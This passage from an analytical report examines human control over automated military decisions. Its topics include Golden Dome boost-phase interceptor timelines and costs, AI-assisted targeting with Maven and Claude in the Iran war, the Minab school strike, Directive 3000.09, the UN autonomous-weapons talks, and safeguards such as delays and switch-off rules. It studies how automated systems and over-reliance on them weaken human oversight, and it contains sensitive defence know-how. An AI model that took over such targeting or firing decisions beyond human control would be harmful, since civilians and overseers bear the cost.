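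Faster patching helps if attacks start an hour after a vulnerability is disclosed, but if they start before disclosure, the defender has no patch to install and can only block suspicious behaviour and isolate machines.

Once attackers are inside a network, a fast response matters more against some than others. The 22 seconds in Help Net Security's headline is the time one group takes to pass its access to another, which is too short for an analyst to review much. But Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11. Mandiant found that criminals aimed for immediate damage while spies tried to stay hidden. Waiting five minutes for human approval makes little difference against a spy who has been in the network for two weeks. The argument that human review is too slow is therefore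 strong for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) but weak for espionage, where the main failure is in detecting the intruder.

Isolating a healthy computer also does harm. Suppose software checks 10,000 computers a day, and attackers control five of them. The software catches four of the five and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, so it isolates about ten healthy computers a day. If these are office laptops, ten people lose some working time. If one is a server that holds a hospital's drug records, or a computer that links an air defence battery to its headquarters, the false alarm could do more harm than an intruder. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had only a poor link to its headquarters.

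If isolating a laptop costs $500 when the alarm is false and saves $100,000 when it is true, isolating it saves money on average when the chance of a real intrusion is above about 0.5 per cent. For a server where both figures are $1 million, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. A defender could reasonably automate the first decision and leave the second to a person. An attacker who learned the rule for the server might fake an intrusion to make the defender isolate it.

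A contributor to The Cipher Brief asks what the person in the loop does. Repeating all of the software's work wastes the time it saved, but a reviewer who repeats none of it seems to add nothing. A reviewer can, however, contribute information the software lacks, for example that engineers are running a test or that surgeons are using the server. American officers did something similar in 1980, when they checked false missile warnings against separate sensor data.

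Counterattacking the apparent source is riskier than blocking it, for the same reasons that retaliation is riskier than interception. Blocking stays inside the defender's own network, but a counterattack depends on knowing who sent the traffic, and attackers commonly work through other people's computers. For example, an attacker might use a hospital's computers in country B to attack country A. If A's software strikes back automatically, it damages the hospital. If B's software then strikes back at A, the two countries enter the kind of spiral described earlier without any further action by the original attacker.

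### Interceptors in orbit

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the missile defence programme now called Golden Dome. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* explains that the programme is meant to stop attacks by Russia and China as well as smaller powers, and that the plan had one layer of interceptors in space and three on land. The order called for space interceptors that could hit a missile in its *boost phase*, while its rocket motors are still burning.

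Later in the flight, warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives a defender much more time. But lightweight decoys follow the same path, and nobody has found a reliable way to tell them apart from the warheads. Intercepting in the boost phase avoids most of that problem but leaves very little time. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) gives the timings for a long-range solid-fuel missile.

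| Seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | Satellites can reliably detect the missile |
| 45 | Computers can first work out where to send an interceptor |
| 75 | Interceptor leaves, if the design allows 30 seconds for a decision |
| 175 | Last moment at which a hit stops the warhead reaching its target |
| 180 | Motors burn out |

Wright considers firing at 45 seconds possible but unwise. Between the 30th and 45th seconds the missile travels less than 10 kilometres, which gives the defender little information about its type or destination. By the 75th second it has gone about 70 kilometres and its first stage has burned out, so the defender knows much more. Booz Allen Hamilton, a company that has proposed such a system, suggested that tracking with AI would let interceptors launch very early. Wright doubts that this would work well even if it were possible, because an interceptor launched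 on a poor estimate needs extra fuel to correct its course.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that the United States would need at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit to stop a single Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel North Korean missile, if the interceptors fired almost automatically. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision would raise that minimum to 3,600.

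The number of interceptors needed more than doubles because each one has less time to fly. In the physicists' example, an interceptor has 120 seconds to reach the missile if it leaves at once, and 90 if it waits. It accelerates at 10 g to 4 kilometres a second, so by a simple calculation it can travel about 400 kilometres in the first case and 280 in the second. Each interceptor guards a circle around itself, and the smaller circle has about half the area of the larger one. Interceptors also keep moving along their orbits, so the defender has to fill the gaps all the way round the Earth.

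The physicists estimate that a 400-interceptor system would cost $8 billion to $13 billion, or roughly $20 million to $32 million per interceptor. At that price, the extra 2,000 interceptors would cost $40 billion to $65 billion, or $1.3 billion to $2.2 billion per second of decision time. Cheaper launches could cut this a great deal. Stopping ten missiles fired together would take about 16,000 interceptors without decision time and 36,000 with it. *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026) gives slightly higher figures of 4,000 interceptors for one missile and 40,000 for ten, both with 30 seconds to decide. The difference is probably because the earlier estimates left out some northern cities, which are harder to protect.

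Even 30 seconds would not be enough to consult the president. In Blair's timeline for a nuclear attack, American warning teams report how confident they are by the fourth minute, when a solid-fuel missile has already burned out. Officials would therefore have to make most of the decision beforehand by specifying which launch sites and flight paths count as threatening, how many interceptors to send at each missile, who may switch the system to automatic, and who may stop it.

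Setting these rules is hard because most large rockets launched in peacetime carry satellites or are being tested. A system left on automatic all year would detect many harmless launches and perhaps never a real attack. If the rules depended on how tense relations were, someone would have to keep changing them, and mistakes would be most dangerous in a crisis.

A mistake would also be more serious than most failed interceptions. The physicists point out that interceptors fired at a North Korean missile would often have to meet it over China, and that any that missed would come down in China or Russia. If the United States shot down a Russian test missile, it would see this as an interception, but Russia might well see it as an attack. Lamb warns that having so little time to decide increases the risk of firing by mistake.

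Space interceptors may never be built. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the $185 billion programme, will not produce them unless they are affordable and can be made in large numbers. The Space Force is aiming for a demonstration in orbit by 2028, and according to Defense Daily, Guetlein will decide on production only after companies have competed to prove that their designs are effective. Pressure to lower the price could weaken human control, because the physicists' figures show that removing the 30 seconds allowed for a human decision would halve the cost.

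Supporters of Golden Dome often describe it as a way to gain time. A speaker on a Reagan Foundation panel with Guetlein said the country had to give the president "more time and more options". The system could allow more time for the decision to retaliate, but not for the decision to fire an interceptor in the boost phase. In *From Earth to Orbit* (2026), Lockheed Martin, which sells missile defences, describes AI as a tool to support human decisions. That role is plausible during the 20 minutes or more when warheads coast through space, but hardly during the boost phase.

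Defenders have more time to respond to slower weapons, provided they detect them. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports the Army's finding that American and allied forces intercepted most of what Iran fired in the opening hours of the war. The undetected drone at Port Shuaiba was an exception.

### Targeting in the war with Iran

The American air campaign against Iran was a planned attack, not an automated response, but it still shows what human approval can consist of when software prepares the decisions.

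General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury in Iran, according to the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, which ran the campaign, gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April. That averages about one target every four minutes over 38 days.

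Officers planned many of these strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, drone and satellite pictures and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield, and suggests which unit should attack a target and with what weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems and let commanders choose a target and a means of attack by clicking on a screen. He was speaking at Palantir's own conference, so his remarks were partly promotional.

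Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, but accounts differ on what the AI contributed. According to Klare, commanders could use the combined system to list targets and rank them by importance. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

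According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Palantir has had time to improve the system since then, and recognising a vehicle in a picture is a different task from checking what a known building is used for.

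The essay in War on the Rocks gives a figure of 86 seconds per decision, which overstates the time pressure because officers did not make all those decisions that day. Caine described "months, and in some cases, years" of planning and hundreds of targets chosen beforehand. The actual split is not public, but if 700 targets had been chosen beforehand and 300 were new, even a single team would have had almost five minutes for each new one.

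### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. President Trump at one point blamed Iran without evidence, but a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was responsible.

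Most of the early reports blamed old intelligence. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two people briefed on the investigation, who said Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes former officials who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the military had built over decades. They said reviewers would also have looked at it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

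Later reports added human and technical failures. According to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people who chose the targets because their computer systems were not connected. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

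Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI for the strike on a school in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

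These accounts could all be true. A site could have stayed on an old list, an analyst's correction could have been lost, and officers in a hurry could have trusted a system that ranked the site highly. But these failures would need different remedies. If reviewers saw only the outdated entry, their approval was not an independent check on it, and an extra hour would have helped only if they had spent it looking at newer pictures or searching the internet, where the school was easy to find.

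If officers ignored alerts, however, they had a reason to check and chose speed instead. This would be the opposite of automation bias, because people would have overridden a correct warning. It would also mean that the pace of the campaign did harm before the day of the strike. If 50 reviewers had divided 1,000 targets among them and worked two 12-hour days, they would have had 72 minutes per target, which is enough to compare an old satellite picture with a new one. Five reviewers would have had seven minutes per target. The Pentagon has not said how many people did this work, but ProPublica reports that the department had dissolved its programme for reducing civilian harm the year before.

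The strike is therefore good evidence that a formal approval can add very little judgement, but weaker evidence that machine speed was the reason, because officials had years to correct the entry for this target. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the project that became Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on machines and cutting short human review. That risk is probably greater for targets the software finds during the fighting, since nobody has examined them beforehand.

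Software could also help people check targets. The essay in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to test every recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic objections. At Minab, a program that searched public records for each address might have found the school, since Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses. But the reports about ignored alerts suggest that warnings alone are not enough, and commanders would probably also have to require someone to answer each one before a strike could go ahead.

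To tell whether officers were exercising judgement, an outsider would need to know how long they looked at each target, what was on their screens and how many targets they rejected. A low rejection rate could mean either careless approval or a good list. A better test would be to slip known schools and hospitals into a practice list and count how many the reviewers rejected.

The full findings on Minab remain secret. The investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and an official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed more examination. In October, the Pentagon's leaders planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon said in October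 that the investigation was still going on, in which case the 30 days would not yet have begun.

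## Rules that keep people in control

People approved the strike on the school in Minab, so a rule that only required human approval would not have prevented it. There are rules for weapons that can fire by themselves and for decisions about nuclear weapons, but very few for software that advises a commander.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 binds the American armed forces and the officials who buy their weapons. An officer who checks the airspace and then switches on an automatic gun may satisfy its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", even if the gun fires ten times without further approval. The judgment must still be human because, as Sari (2026) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person.

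The 2023 version is more exact about design and approval. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or get new instructions. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this review if the need is urgent.

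Human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships can skip the senior review if they do not target people. A weapon that automatically fired back at the launcher would probably need the review, because it would do more than intercept. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons. This is a serious gap, because spirals of automatic retaliation are most plausible there. It also does not treat a program like Maven, which recommends targets to an officer, as an autonomous weapon.

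The update the president ordered in June 2026 was due by the end of September. Under a 2023 law, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any change to the text within 30 days, and a 2024 law requires it to report which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Outsiders can check little else, because the reviews are not public.

The first version of the directive appeared in 2012, nine years after Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Its requirements for testing, training and clear controls address the faults that investigators found, so it might have helped if it had been in force then. But it was in force when the USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets in 2024. The people who decided to fire had the authority to refuse, but they lacked a working identification system and an accurate picture of who was in the air.

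### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement rules out a machine deciding alone on nuclear retaliation. It does not cover interception, conventional weapons or the warnings that reach a president, and it does not define control. A president who approved a launch after seven minutes, relying entirely on a computer's assessment, would still meet that standard. Even the Soviet Perimeter system might have met it, because a few officers in a bunker would have decided whether to send the launch order.

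The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep people in control of the actions critical to informing decisions about nuclear use as well as those critical to carrying them out. That promise also covers warning and analysis, where governments are more likely to introduce AI. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, was not a party to either statement.

In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. The policy sets no penalty. A 2023 bill would have denied funding to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

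Governments would find it very hard to check each other's promises to keep people in control. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. An inspector might confirm that an officer sits at the console, but not that the officer would ever question a warning on the screen. Such promises would have made no difference in the known false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, because people were already making the decisions.

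### The UN talks

The broadest set of rules is still a draft. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 their expert group adopted eleven principles, which the United States helped draft. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that, under these principles, people cannot delegate their responsibility for obeying the law of war to machines.

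Between 2024 and 2026 the experts worked out "elements" that a future agreement could contain. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. It prohibits their use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements, and make sure they can deactivate the weapon in time. They should also provide understandable displays and reduce automation bias as far as possible.

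The version the experts adopted in September 2026 was weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable and its actions traceable.

Automated interception was one of the harder problems. One proposal would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross left room for such systems by arguing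 that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not always mean controlling the weapon directly. Israel's delegate said people could exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it.

Under the draft measures, a state can keep its automatic defences if it sets limits beforehand. However, the Red Cross acknowledged that the measures contained no specific thresholds, so a limit on duration could be ten minutes or ten days. Canada did not regard the measures as obligations. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey understood that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control.

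In the same transcript, the chair explains that coverage depends on what a system can do. Patriot and Aegis can both fire automatically, so the draft would probably cover them even when a crew fires by hand. Clearer displays might have helped the crew of the USS Vincennes, and a limit on target types might have saved the Tornado, which the computer misidentified because its definition of a missile was too broad. But each government would judge for itself whether its displays were clear enough. The draft's requirement to investigate incidents applies to possible violations of the law of war, which don't normally include shooting down one's own pilots by mistake.

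By September, 70 of the treaty's 128 members supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

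At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Austria had warned in September that further discussion without the aim of negotiating would not settle the remaining disputes.

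| Rule | Automated interception | Automated retaliation | Advice to commanders | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, with lighter approval | Yes, except cyber weapons | Hardly | The Pentagon, and Congress in part |
| US-China statement, 2024 | No | Nuclear only | No | Each government, on itself |
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | No | Nuclear only | Nuclear only | Each government, on itself |
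| US law of December 2024 | No | Nuclear only, as policy | Nuclear only, in part | Congress |
| UN elements, 2026 | Yes | Yes, if a weapon does it | Hardly | Each government, on itself |

### Limits on place, time and target

Armed forces can adopt practical safeguards without waiting for a treaty. The simplest is to let a weapon fire automatically only at certain kinds of target, inside a fixed area and for a fixed time. Tight limits reduce the uncertainty described in the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026), which calls for a new agreement and argues that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where.

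Suppose 10 friendly aircraft pass a battery every hour, and its automatic mode mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile and fires at it. With automatic mode on all day, the battery would fire at a friendly aircraft about every 42 days, compared with about every 1,000 days if the mode were on for only one hour a day.

These limits can also stop a weapon from firing when it is needed. At Port Shuaiba, the Iranian drone hit about 20 minutes after the "all clear", when a timer might well have switched an automatic gun off. A cap of ten engagements would fail against 20 missiles unless a commander noticed the massed attack in time to raise it.

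It is also hard to say where automation is safe. Ray Ramos, who led a U.S. Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground (Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*). He is probably right that computers find a street harder to interpret than the sky. Yet the Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg accidents all involved aircraft in flight, and ships fired in two of them. Automatic defense is easy when the sky is empty, but the sky over a battlefield is often full of friendly aircraft.

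### Delays and independent sensors

A delay helps most when it applies only to actions that nobody can undo. Software can start a bomber's engines or isolate a laptop immediately, because people can reverse both. A missile launch would have to wait for a fixed period or a second decision. The five-second trading pause of 2010 worked similarly by giving participants time to reconsider.

Even a short compulsory delay may leave too little time to intercept a missile. In the earlier example, the captain of a ship facing a subsonic missile had 42 seconds, so a 30-second wait would leave 12. With the faster missile, the captain had no time to spare.

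A compulsory ten-minute wait before nuclear retaliation would effectively rule out prompt launch and so risk losing missiles in their silos. But it would have given officers enough time to dismiss the false alarm of November 1979, which took them less than six minutes.

Officers can use the delay to check another sensor, as Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to do after the 1980 alarms. Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack means missing more real attacks, but a defender can avoid some of these misses by requiring confirmation only for certain responses. If two independent sensors each detect 99 per cent of attacks, acting on an alarm from either will catch 99.99 per cent, so this is the better rule for sending people to shelter. Requiring an alarm from both would catch about 98 per cent but produce fewer false alarms, which makes it the better rule for a counterstrike.

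Agreement between sources means much less if they share a fault or an expectation. In August 2009, Ramos had radio intercepts that indicated the enemy was closing in, and both the snipers and the machine-gun team reported enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers were expecting an enemy because of the intercepts, which may have made them readier to see one. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but it could have helped only if at least one source had disagreed.

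### Hotlines

A hotline lets one government tell another that a launch was an accident or that an alert is only a precaution. It costs very little, and it addresses a danger that better sensors cannot remove, because a rival may detect a launch or an alert correctly and still misread the reason for it. Brezhnev had to express his concern about the November 1979 alarm to Carter in writing, after the danger was over.

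A hotline may fail because the other side may not answer or may not believe the caller. China declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. An attacker could also use a call to buy time. A hotline is therefore most useful when machines on both sides have to stop after a fixed number of exchanges. Otherwise, in the model with one exchange a minute, the violence would triple about every six minutes while officials set up the call.

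Armed forces also need communication lines to their own units, as the Tornado and Gettysburg accidents showed. The rules need to let anyone who hears a call to stop shooting on such a line halt the firing, much as any sailor can stop a landing on a carrier.

### Practice in refusing advice

Crews can practise refusing a machine's advice if instructors add unannounced wrong identifications to exercises. Instructors should count how many of these the crews accept and how many correct identifications they reject. The gap between the West Point cadets and the public suggests that groups can differ considerably in how they respond to a machine's advice, but it doesn't suggest that a course would produce that difference.

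Training of this kind could easily make crews reject too many correct identifications. Suppose a computer is wrong once in every 100 identifications. If training cut the chance of accepting a mistake from the public's 18 per cent to the cadets' 8 per cent, it would prevent one accepted mistake in every 1,000 identifications. If it also made crews reject 1 per cent more of the correct identifications, they would wrongly reject about ten more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error would do. It almost certainly is for a counterstrike, but it may not be for an interceptor facing a real missile.

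This safeguard is one of the few that directly address advice to commanders. At Minab, a reviewer who had practised with known schools hidden in the target list might have looked for newer pictures. But officials who ignored warnings for the sake of speed would also have needed more time, or orders to use the time they had.

### Deciding beforehand when to switch off

Doctrine can list the conditions under which a crew must leave automatic mode, such as a failed identification system, a lost data link, friendly aircraft returning through the area, or a target that only one radar detects. A junior officer then does not have to argue with a superior, or justify overriding the computer, in the middle of an attack.

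Writing the rule beforehand also lets the army test it. In 2003, commanders improvised a standby arrangement for Patriot. If Hawley is right that a flaw in this arrangement contributed to the death of the F/A-18 pilot, one exercise might have exposed the flaw before he was killed.

A rule for switching off automatic fire works only if someone notices the condition that triggers it. The people on duty aboard the Gettysburg did not know that their identification system was faulty, so a rule about that fault would not have helped. A rule about returning aircraft might have helped if the crew had known that some jets were still in the air. That rule would also have had to restrict shots fired by people, because switching off automatic fire does not correct a wrong label on a screen.

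The enemy may learn the conditions too. If a battery stops automatic fire when its data link is jammed, an attacker will jam the link before sending missiles. An army could therefore leave the exact thresholds out of its manuals, keep them secret and change them often.

### Rivals who ignore the rules

Opponents of restraint argue that it gives an advantage to whoever ignores it. Russia told the other governments in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

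The argument against a restriction is strong when the restriction would weaken defence during an attack. A navy that banned automatic interception would lose ships to one that did not, even if a treaty bound both to the ban. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because the same launcher can operate with or without human approval. This is a good reason to limit automatic interception instead of prohibiting it.

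The argument that restraint helps rivals is much weaker against most of the other safeguards. A rival gains nothing when an American battery avoids shooting down an American jet, and training crews to question their screens does not harm the other side. Waiting before retaliating adds little risk for a country whose submarines would survive an attack. In the spiral model, one side's restraint can even be enough to end the escalation. But a country still needs forces that can withstand a deliberate attack.

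### Rules under fire

The texts show what governments have promised, but crews under attack may act differently. In 1991, for example, crews used Patriot's automatic mode in ways that differed from the Army's early instructions.

The weapons could provide better evidence. A system can record when a crew changed its mode, what the screen showed, how long the operator looked at it and whether they refused any shots. Investigators could then compare what the crew did with the rules after every engagement, including those that ended well. Governments may resist sharing these records because an enemy could learn from them, and operators may fear that investigators will use them to assign blame. The reference to traceability that was dropped from the UN text would have been a modest step towards keeping such records.
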